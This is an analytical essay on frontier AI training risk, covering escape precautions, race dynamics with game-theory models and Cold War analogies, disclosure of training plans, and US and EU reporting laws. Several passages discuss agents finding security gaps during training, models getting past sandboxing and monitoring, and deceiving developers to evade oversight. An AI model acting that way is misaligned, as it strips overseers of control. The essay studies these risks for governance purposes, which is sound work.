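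Defenders of the narrower approach can reply that an unnamed risk gives no rule for action. Unforeseen danger can't be ruled out for any model, even a harmless one, so the category would either block every training run or change nothing. For example, Zvi scored the late-2023 model GPT-4-Turbo at about 2.2 for unknown unknowns, on a scale where 4 is Critical, but no test supports the number, and it is hard to say what would have raised it to 3.

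Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives the reply some support. Its two writers say they have no special knowledge of AI, but they argue from long experience of environmental debates that people should examine the actual pathways to catastrophe, and that new risks usually resemble old ones more than either side admits. The incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026 mostly fit this view, since exposed credentials, software flaws and misconfigured services are familiar problems. But knowing about these kinds of problems did not help OpenAI find the particular gap before its agents did.

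The objection applies less to the 2025 framework than Zvi suggests, because the framework partly tracks abilities instead of routes. One reason it gives for its High threshold in cybersecurity is that a model able to get past sandboxing and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. A developer can test for that ability without knowing which gap the model would use. The framework also lets OpenAI argue that a model is too weak to carry out a severe harm on its own, which covers every route. This argument is the best available answer to unforeseen routes, but it holds only while the model is that weak, and OpenAI can hardly use it for a model that it rates Critical at hacking.

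Zvi is right that a list of routes will fail against a capable enough model, but a category for unforeseen routes, with no way to measure the risk, would not have helped OpenAI decide when to stop. A workable rule must depend on things a developer can observe even when nobody has identified the danger, such as how much more capable the model is than earlier ones, what it can access, and whether a decision can be undone.

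### Precautions that do not depend on a list

A safety margin is a deliberate gap between what a developer believes is safe and what it allows. In 2023, Zvi called for stopping training before the Critical level, which would create such a margin. He added that no small team can draw out everything a model can do, and that thresholds should allow for this.

It is hard to decide how wide the margin should be. A bridge engineer can measure the load and the strength of the steel in the same units, but no such unit exists for a model's ability to escape. An OpenAI proposal reported in December 2026 would have companies prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a capability threshold. The thresholds would be based on other tests and on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity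 is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity may therefore not capture much of what makes an agent good at escaping.

Small steps in capability reduce the need for a wide margin. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, the next thousand runs will resemble the previous thousand, so the clean record is better evidence about them. Any escape is also more likely to be a clumsy first attempt that staff can learn from. The 2023 framework applied this idea when it included a commitment to test at regular intervals of computing power during a run. But a small increase in general ability can give an agent the one skill it still needed to escape, and a new tool can make it much more capable without any further training. Stopping to test after each small step also takes time, which a developer under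 competitive pressure will resent.

Physical disconnection blocks every escape route that needs a network, including those nobody has thought of. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access, and uses network and cloud perimeters to cut off the entire cluster. This is a strong measure, but the perimeters depend on configuration, which can contain mistakes that physical disconnection would avoid. Even complete physical isolation leaves routes through the people who read the outputs, the drives they carry, and the eventual transfer of the weights to other machines. Isolation is also poorly suited to some training tasks. A model can learn to search using a stored copy of the web, but to learn to work with live services, it needs either a convincing imitation of them or a connection.

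Reversible decisions help when other precautions have failed. OpenAI's guidelines cover pausing a run and rolling it back to an earlier state, and *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express describes an alert that would reach a person on call and automatically pause the affected run before it led to harm. The failed stop on 20 September lengthened an exposure from perhaps 15 minutes to nearly three hours, so developers need to rehearse these controls on working systems.

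OpenAI abandoned the model involved in that incident, losing the training already done, and planned a new run. It could do so because the agent had only asked a chatbot some questions. Going back to an earlier checkpoint would not recover stolen weights or unsend a message to a stranger. A developer should therefore demand more evidence before taking a step that is harder to undo. Another day of training on a disconnected cluster requires relatively little evidence, since staff can discard the result, but connecting the same model to the internet requires much more.

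## How a training plan can make rivals speed up

Every precaution against theft or escape takes time, and a developer has less time when a rival is close behind. News of a planned training run can make that rival speed up. The developer may then face more pressure, because of its own plan, when it later decides whether to pause, test again or abandon a checkpoint.

### How rivals learn of a plan

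A large training run is hard to keep secret because the developer has to buy chips, find buildings and electricity for them, hire staff and raise money, all of which involve outsiders.

A rival that learns of a chip order can roughly estimate the largest training run the chips could support. Suppose a company orders 100,000 chips, each able to do about 400 trillion useful operations a second. In 90 days they could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, which the rival can compare with its own runs. The rival still wouldn't know how good the model would be, or whether the company will use all the chips for one run.

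Fundraising usually reveals more, because investors want to know what they are paying for. In 2023 the news site TechCrunch obtained a pitch deck in which Anthropic described a future model, tentatively called Claude-Next. Anthropic said the model would be ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the time and would require a billion dollars over 18 months, according to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. It also predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" (AIwire, 2023). A rival who read this learned the model's approximate size, cost and date, and that Anthropic thought latecomers might never catch up.

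Companies also announce plans themselves, often with a target date, to attract customers, staff or investors. A date gives rivals something to beat even if the company later misses it. Other plans leak. In March 2026, Anthropic exposed information about Mythos Preview, including a draft blog post in a publicly searchable data store. After Fortune (2026) reviewed the material, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model and called it "a step change". Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public that year. According to *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a Reuters report published by Daily Sabah (2026), executives at each company pressed their advisers for news of the other's plans, and some banks put up internal barriers to stop leaks.

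Unless rivals hear about a company's training plan, they mostly see its finished products. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of competition between AI companies, assumes that a company's internal capabilities become visible only after a delay, when it deploys them. News of a plan lets rivals react sooner, possibly before training starts.

### What the news changes

A rival that learns of a large run may conclude that it is further behind than it thought. It may then spend more, test less or release sooner. Or it may give up. Economists studied this reaction in the 1980s in models of companies competing to invent something first.

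News can also show a rival that something is feasible, so it no longer has to wonder whether the effort will succeed. A plan is weaker evidence of feasibility than a working system because the planner may be wrong. In one example of a response to results rather than a plan, three people told Reuters that Dario Amodei moved Anthropic's researchers towards reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them.

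A rival can also use the news to raise money by telling investors that it will fall behind unless it can pay for an equally large training run. That money can have lasting effects. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) argued that whichever company reached the stock market first would gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and staff. Governments may also offer subsidies or lighter rules if a company convinces them that a foreign competitor is ahead.

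Suppose a leader is 6 months ahead of its nearest rival and plans 4 months of safety work on a new model before using it widely. If nothing changes, it will finish 2 months before the rival has a comparable model. But the leader announces the training run, and the rival responds by speeding up and getting there 3 months sooner. The leader now has time for only 3 of the 4 months of safety work before the rival catches up. It can drop the remaining month of work, or complete it and let the rival go first. If the rival had gained only 2 months, the leader would still have had time for all the planned work.

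The total harm may be greater than one lost month, because the rival may have gained its 3 months by cutting its own tests. But the announcement may not have caused all of that speedup. If the rival had already ordered more chips and would have been 2 months faster anyway, the announcement shortened the leader's lead by 1 month, and if the rival would have been 3 months faster anyway, it didn't shorten the lead at all. To judge a real case, we need to know what the rival would have done without the news.

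### A model in which knowledge is dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has five parts:

- There are n teams, each with a level of skill drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
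- A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins by building its AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The value of µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, a team gains little by dropping its precautions, because differences in skill usually decide the winner.

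The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own safety level while the others kept theirs. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, they all choose the same safety level, s. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = µ/(en), capped at 1.

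If each team knows only its own skill, x, the equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. Weaker teams take more risks. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with a skill of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, while a team with a skill of 1.8 chooses 0.9 and still wins.

If every team knows everyone's skill, the result depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the second team has to set its own safety just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. The second team therefore does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader has to keep its safety at or below that level to stay in front. With an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead can have a safety level of at most 0.3. The same logic applies to the six-month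 case, where the leader's safety work could take no longer than its lead.

The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | No information | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone's skill is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

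Knowing more can raise the danger because each kind of knowledge leads some teams to take risks. When every team's skill is public, the danger arises when the top two teams are close in skill, which happens fairly often. When teams know only their own skill, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. That is usually less likely than a close race at the top, so private knowledge is safer in the first two rows. Public knowledge is safer in the last row, where enmity is moderate and risk-taking matters more than skill.

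Armstrong and colleagues also found that less enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, but not always when each team knows only its own skill.

### What luck does to the result

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and a weaker team may have the right idea first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. As before, each state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety level. But the first state's chance of winning is now

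exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is the "decisiveness" of the race, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. Suppose two equally capable states have the same safety level, and one of them lowers its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to about 52 percent if m is 1, 62 percent if m is 5 and 88 percent if m is 20. If m is infinite, it wins for certain, as in the earlier model.

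More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because cutting precautions improves a state's chance of winning. When decisiveness is very low, cutting precautions barely improves that chance, and both states choose full safety.

In both models, a race is safest when nobody knows anything about anyone's capability, and enmity makes it more dangerous. The models differ on whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities (public knowledge) or only their own. With high enmity and no luck, Armstrong and colleagues generally find public knowledge more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues find this only when decisiveness is high. In the setting they chart, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge is the safer of the two until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6.

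This is because luck matters most in a close race. When two states know they are almost level, a tiny edge can decide the outcome, so both cut their precautions. If luck also plays a small part in the outcome, that edge is worth much less, and both restore their precautions. A state that knows only its own capability expects a larger gap on average, so the same amount of luck changes its odds less and it adjusts its precautions less. In particular, states that suspect they are behind keep taking risks, whereas if capabilities were public, they might have seen that the gap was too wide to be worth racing.

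The disagreement can also be small. For the same setting without luck, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49 percent whether capabilities are public or private.

Neither model fully describes what happens when a company announces a training run. Both assume that any information about capability is accurate, but a company may exaggerate in its announcement. Both also fix the number of competitors and their resources, so they leave out rivals who raise money or enter the race because of the news. They are most useful for predicting how a developer reacts when it learns who is ahead.

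### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in an AI development race, using 338 participants matched in pairs. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised a player's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. This risk could reach at most 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

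The results did not support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, the best predictor was the rival's most recent choice. Other things being equal, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 1.9 times higher after the rival had chosen unsafely.

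The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, players who were behind made more unsafe choices, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among participants who had just chosen unsafely, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction. The experiment is therefore better evidence that developers copy a rival's haste than that being behind is enough to make them careless. Participants saw what their rivals did, but no announcements of future plans.

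### AI companies since 2022

News that a lab is developing a model can hurry a rival, even if the lab delays the release. In the clearest documented case, OpenAI heard a rumour in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, Daily Sabah reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible, and the company released ChatGPT about two weeks later. Anthropic had trained its first version of Claude early that year, but later said it had held the model back to do safety research.

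OpenAI would probably have released something similar anyway. Its staff were already working on an assistant and a chat interface, and managers had considered launching in March 2023. The rumour therefore seems to have brought the release forward by three or four months. The account comes from four unnamed people and concerns a product release. It doesn't show that OpenAI trained a larger model because of the rumour, or that it skipped a particular test.

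ChatGPT then led Google to declare a "code red" because its chief executive feared for its search business (Goldman, 2025). According to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, some OpenAI employees had been sceptical before the launch, and the product's popularity surprised the company. Google was responding to a product that people were already using, and it did enough AI research that it would presumably have built a competitor eventually. Wanting to catch up also did not make Google fast. In November 2023, The Information reported that it had delayed Gemini, its intended competitor to OpenAI's model.

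After Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Altman declared a code red of his own at OpenAI, postponed several projects and moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, but it had probably finished the model before the code red. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reported the company's account that it had worked on the model for many months, and some customers had been testing it for several weeks.

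The pressure may still have affected the release date. A press report reproduced by techyes said OpenAI had intended to launch GPT-5.2 later in December, in which case it moved the launch up by less than three weeks. Some employees apparently wanted more time to develop the model, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025). Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* (2025) reported that Gemini 3 affected ChatGPT less than Altman had feared. A company can therefore rush a release because it overestimates a threat, and it cannot recover the lost testing time afterwards.

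One company's fundraising plans can also look like a reaction to another's. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI followed a week later. But OpenAI had already told some investors that it might list as early as September, and many advisers had expected it to file first. Anthropic's filing could have changed the timing of OpenAI's by a few weeks at most.

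The 2023 pitch deck and the Mythos leak are closer to news of a training plan, but no published account seems to connect either with a rival's decision. The leak also concerned a model that Anthropic had already trained. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that rumours and launches have moved release dates and priorities by weeks or months. It does not yet show that one company's plan for a training run led another to start a run sooner or make it larger. This may be because it hasn't happened, or because companies rarely explain why they started a run.

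The same history suggests that the AI race has not been very decisive so far. Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, then gained ground with an update to its programming tool in late 2025, around the time Gemini 3 alarmed OpenAI. When companies that fall behind can catch up, the model with luck suggests that public knowledge of capabilities is relatively safe. This could change if AI systems speed up AI research so much that a small lead grows into a large one, as the pitch deck predicted. Even if the prediction is wrong, companies that believe it will be more willing to cut precautions, and a company that repeats it to investors spreads the belief.

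### Missiles, satellites and the atomic bomb

Cold War planners also had to judge a rival from incomplete information. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed his factories were making missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and fear of a "missile gap" grew. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the boast as an attempt to make the United States give up, which failed because the Soviet Union never backed it with proof. The United States believed it was behind but did not know by how much, so it hurried. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

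There is some reason to doubt Emery-Xu and colleagues' suggestion that honest disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. The United States tested its first long-range missile in 1958, so it must have been developing one before it could react to Khrushchev's boast. It went from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 between 1961 and 1965, after learning that its estimates had been wrong. The false belief can explain some of the early urgency, but most of the build-up came when the United States knew it was ahead.

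The United States sped up its satellite programme only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Each side already knew that the other had a satellite programme, but President Eisenhower had given his own delayed programme low priority because his government underestimated Soviet progress. After the launch he made it a priority, and the first American satellite was in orbit within four months. The United States would have launched one eventually, so Sputnik affected the timing and, later, the scale of its space effort. From 1964 to 1966 the country spent more than 4 percent of its federal budget on its space agency to win the wider space race. If AI companies behave similarly, a rival's published plan may affect them less than its first convincing result.

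A race can also start without an announcement. During the Second World War, the American government did not know how close German scientists were to an atomic bomb, and that uncertainty helped to drive the Manhattan Project, its own programme to build one. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

The race to build an atomic bomb became more dangerous as the path to one became clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important fission results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and by 1944 the project's cost had reached 0.4 percent of national income. Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere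 and privately urged a delay for more calculations. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some worry remained until after the first test.

Fear of Germany better explains why the project started than why it didn't slow down. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after it had become clear that Germany would lose the war. Once a government has built an organisation to win a race, the organisation may continue at the same speed even without a rival.

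Secrecy has sometimes prevented a race. South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret, assembling its first in 1979 and five more by 1990, and its rivals did not respond by building their own. It is hard to know whether they would or could have built them had they known more. But these rivals were not already competing with South Africa to build a bomb. American scientists, by contrast, knew that fission was possible and had reason to expect a German project.

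AI developers are closer to the wartime position. Each knows that its rivals are training stronger models, so if a company conceals a training run, its rivals have to guess the run's size and may guess too high. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing can also increase secrecy and reduce both cooperation on safety research and the time available for it. A reasonable aim is to tell rivals enough to rule out the worst case without giving them a date to beat. This is one argument for confidential reports to a body that can check them.

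### How weight security affects the race

Securing model weights against theft can encourage racing because it helps the winner keep its advantage for longer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between racing and a moratorium. A player's payoff is 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. W is small if the loser can steal the winner's model. Securing the weights makes W larger, which gives both players more reason to race.

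Suppose that winning is worth 1 to a country and losing is worth 1 − W. Racing raises its chance of winning from 40 to 60 percent but brings a 15 percent chance of a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. Its expected payoff is 1 − 0.6W without racing and 0.85 × (1 − 0.4W) with racing. If W is 0.2, the country holds back, because that is worth 0.88 and racing is worth 0.78. If W is 0.8, it races, because holding back is worth 0.52 and racing 0.58. The two options are equal when W is about 0.58. The probabilities are invented, but they show how better security could encourage a race by raising W, without changing how dangerous the technology is.

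Securing a model's weights can also lead a rival state to imagine that the model is more dangerous than it is, because the state can't steal the model and find out what it does.

Weak security can do harm in the opposite way, by letting a rival catch up and making the race closer. In the six-month case, suppose the rival steals the leader's model and uses it to cut the gap to one month. The leader then has time for only one of the four months of safety work, a greater loss than the announcement caused. Soviet spying probably brought the first Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two, according to research that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite. A leader that can't rule out a theft may also rush even when its rival is still far behind.

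Theft also adds a group that can cause a disaster. In a second version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the overall risk depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. The more the loser's choices matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because each side benefits less from its own precautions. A thief that runs and further trains a stolen model, probably with fewer precautions than the developer, fits this version well.

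Whether a smaller gap is more dangerous depends partly on how hostile the competitors are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that with moderate hostility, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so theft that lets it catch up could lead it to take the risk. With high hostility, a laggard may take risks while it is still behind, and Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of this work, a larger gap made the race more dangerous. Theft that narrowed the gap could then, in principle, reduce the danger.

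The argument that security encourages racing is sound in theory but a poor reason to leave weights unprotected. It applies mainly to states that want sole possession of a powerful model. Companies compete largely for customers, and since a thief would struggle to sell access to a stolen model, better security adds little to what a company gains by winning. Theft also does more direct harm, because whoever takes the weights has a dangerous model whether or not anyone is racing. Good security helps a leader keep a lead of months that it could use for safety work, but under competitive pressure the leader may still spend that time training a stronger model.

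## What to disclose about a training run, and to whom

A developer that expects its plans to make rivals speed up has a good reason to keep them secret, but regulators and other outsiders can't judge the risks of a run they don't know about, or ask how the company will protect the weights and who has tested the sandbox. Regulators need to know the size and date of a run, but rivals could use the same facts to work out how fast they have to move, and thieves could use them to work out when there will be something worth stealing.

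A developer can resolve part of the conflict by disclosing different things to different audiences. The public, including legislators and journalists, needs enough information to tell whether the company keeps its promises and whether the law should change, but rivals and thieves can also read anything made public. A regulator needs to know early enough to object. An auditor needs raw records, such as system settings and logs, but only a few people have to see them, and they can sign confidentiality agreements. A rival needs little more than warnings about flaws that its own systems may share and, if the companies have agreed to hold back, some proof that the others are doing so.

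### What each disclosure buys and costs

| Fact about the run | What outsiders can do with it | What it may cost | Who could have it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it exists | Ask for a risk assessment | Rivals and thieves learn of a new model long before release | Regulator and auditor before the start; public later |
| Its size | Apply legal thresholds; compare it with earlier runs | Reveals budget and strategy; rivals may match it | Regulator exactly; public as a rough range |
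| Its dates | Inspect before the risky stages | Gives rivals a date to beat and thieves a time to strike | Regulator and auditor only, until the run ends |
| Expected abilities | Judge whether the planned security is enough | Suggests to rivals what is feasible; may be wrong, or a sales pitch | Regulator in detail; public as the danger levels the model may reach |
| Safeguards | Find weaknesses; hold the company to its promises | Helps attackers, dishonest staff and models get round them | Auditor in full; public in outline |
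| Incidents | Warn other developers; test claims of safety | Embarrassment and lawsuits; details may help attackers until repairs are complete | Victims at once; regulator within days; public after repairs |

The last column is a judgement about a typical case. Incident reports offer the best balance of benefit and risk in the table because they cover past events and so reveal little about the next run. After the Hugging Face break-in, Amodei (2026) urged every frontier company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to act as if the incident had been its own. Other companies could do that only because OpenAI and the investigators had published what happened.

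It is harder to decide who should see the details of a developer's safeguards. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that these details could help a misaligned model as well as a human attacker. Models learn from public text, so a description that a company publishes may end up in the training data of a later model that the company has to contain.

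### Openness against confidentiality

Outsiders find faults that a company's own staff miss. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers also found ways past Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters after the companies gave them versions that the public could not use. These testers needed access to the systems but did not need the companies to publish anything. Publication adds pressure, because a company's staff, board and critics can hold it to safeguards it has stated publicly. If a regulator does nothing about an alarming report, only public knowledge is likely to make it act.

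One reason to withhold a fact about a training run is that the company can still publish it later, but can't take it back once it is public. Charnock and colleagues note that information about a model's family or computing power could reveal a new pretraining run well before release. If a company publicly reported a large shift of computing power towards internal use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own automated research. Describing the defences against dishonest employees also helps those employees evade them.

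Secrecy protects less than companies hope, however, because chip orders and fundraising reveal much about a large run. Companies also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to safety. One, listed by Charnock and colleagues, is the risk that regulators will object when they learn how little human oversight a model has, but that is a reason to tell the regulator. Companies therefore have a strong case for withholding the date and design of a future run from the public, but a weak one for withholding them from an official who must keep them secret.

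Confidential reporting creates its own security risk, because an office that holds the plans of every frontier developer is an excellent target for spies. The office needs security comparable to that of the companies it supervises, and it should avoid collecting details it has no use for.

### Proposals for reporting on internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report what their internal models can do, what those models actually do, what safeguards apply, and which rules govern their use. Some of this can be reported as numbers, such as how long models work without human steering or what share of changes to the training software a human expert reviews. These figures are good evidence of how likely a model is to do harm unnoticed. For example, if a company accepts 1,000 changes a day and experts review 95 percent of them, 50 changes a day get no expert review.

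They would also have developers report scores on tests of AI research ability after every major update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. The public would get summaries, and regulators or auditors would get the sensitive details.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on the means, motive and opportunity behind two threats, misbehaving models and dishonest insiders. For a model, the report would cover its abilities, evidence of motive, including results from tests that tempt it to misbehave, and its opportunity to cause harm, which depends on its permissions and how closely the company monitors it. For insiders, the report would cover how much more harm the internal model makes possible than public ones do, how the company vets staff, and how many people have access. Delaney and colleagues would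 put the insider part in a confidential annex.

They want a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, with an argument for why that use is safe. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. A company that reports every three months could have had no report due in that time.

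Both proposals concern models that a company has already put into use, so they could miss a theft during pretraining or an escape during RL. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, a late-November proposal from Dario Amodei would require companies to assess safety, alignment and security risks before training a new frontier model as well as before using it internally. It would also require them to disclose serious incidents publicly.

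Zvi supports such reports but doubts that anyone can write a requirement that a company could not game. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he notes that Anthropic already has one document for California's law and a separate scaling policy that it treats as the real one. He asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they are good enough. Without someone in that role, a bad report might show that a company isn't taking the exercise seriously, but it wouldn't stop the training run.

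### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to announce a training run. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. A run on 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass the threshold in about three days. Its developer would know this before starting because, as the Act's preamble notes, companies allocate computing power in advance.

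The notice goes to the Commission, which has to protect trade secrets but also publishes a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. The notice has to show that the model meets the condition, so it contains little about safeguards. It is also unclear how far the Act covers a model that a company only uses internally, and Delaney and colleagues find no explicit answer in the Act's rules on assessing risk.

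The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires more disclosure. Signatories must tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop other models. They must also describe their security measures and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

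California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, with redactions where necessary, that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Before using a model extensively inside the company, they must review whether their precautions are adequate. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

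The California law also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of the weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a company that discovered a theft that had hurt no one might have no duty to report it under this law. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count without any injury, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

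New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly identical rules on internal use but shortens the general deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours.

| Duty | Recipient | Public or confidential | Does it reach back to training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice of computing power | European Commission | Confidential, though the Commission lists the models | Yes, once the developer knows the run will pass the threshold |
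| Model report under the EU Code | AI Office | Mostly confidential | In part, because it describes earlier use |
| California safety framework | Everyone | Public, with redactions | Only in general terms |
| California summaries of internal risk | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential | Only where training overlaps with internal use |
| California incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential; the state publishes anonymous totals | Yes, if the incident fits the definition |

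None of these laws makes a company tell the public that a run is about to start, which suits the aim of not hurrying rivals. The larger weakness is that the European notice to regulators comes early but contains little about safety, while the American reports contain more but may come after months of training. Delaney and colleagues add that neither American law sets a minimum standard for the plan a company must write and follow. A developer could therefore comply by writing a plan with weak precautions and following it.

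### Agreeing to slow down together

Reporting rules control who hears about a plan, while joint commitments try to change how a rival reacts to it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating, yet each does better by defecting whatever the other does. A company that slows down alone loses ground, so each keeps going even if all of them would prefer a slower pace.

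Willison reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, because they thought the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" for one (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

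In his September essay, Amodei turned the idea into three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and OpenAI soon followed. The second step would remove companies' reason to race, but Amodei concedes that parts of it are legally difficult.

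The difficulty is antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. A joint pause can closely resemble such an agreement, and so can an exchange of training schedules. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of an investigation may deter companies from cooperating even when cooperation would clearly do good. An article in Lawfare calls the coordinated pause the sharpest form of the problem. It quotes a leading developer that expects it would slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did so too. The developer gives up nothing by saying this until companies can lawfully discuss the terms of a pause and check that others are keeping to them.

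Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to create a standards body that could help, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compared the plan to the industry-run regulator of American brokers. The body would write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and define what companies' voluntary commitments mean in practice, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

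The body's founders first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body without federal oversight by early 2027.

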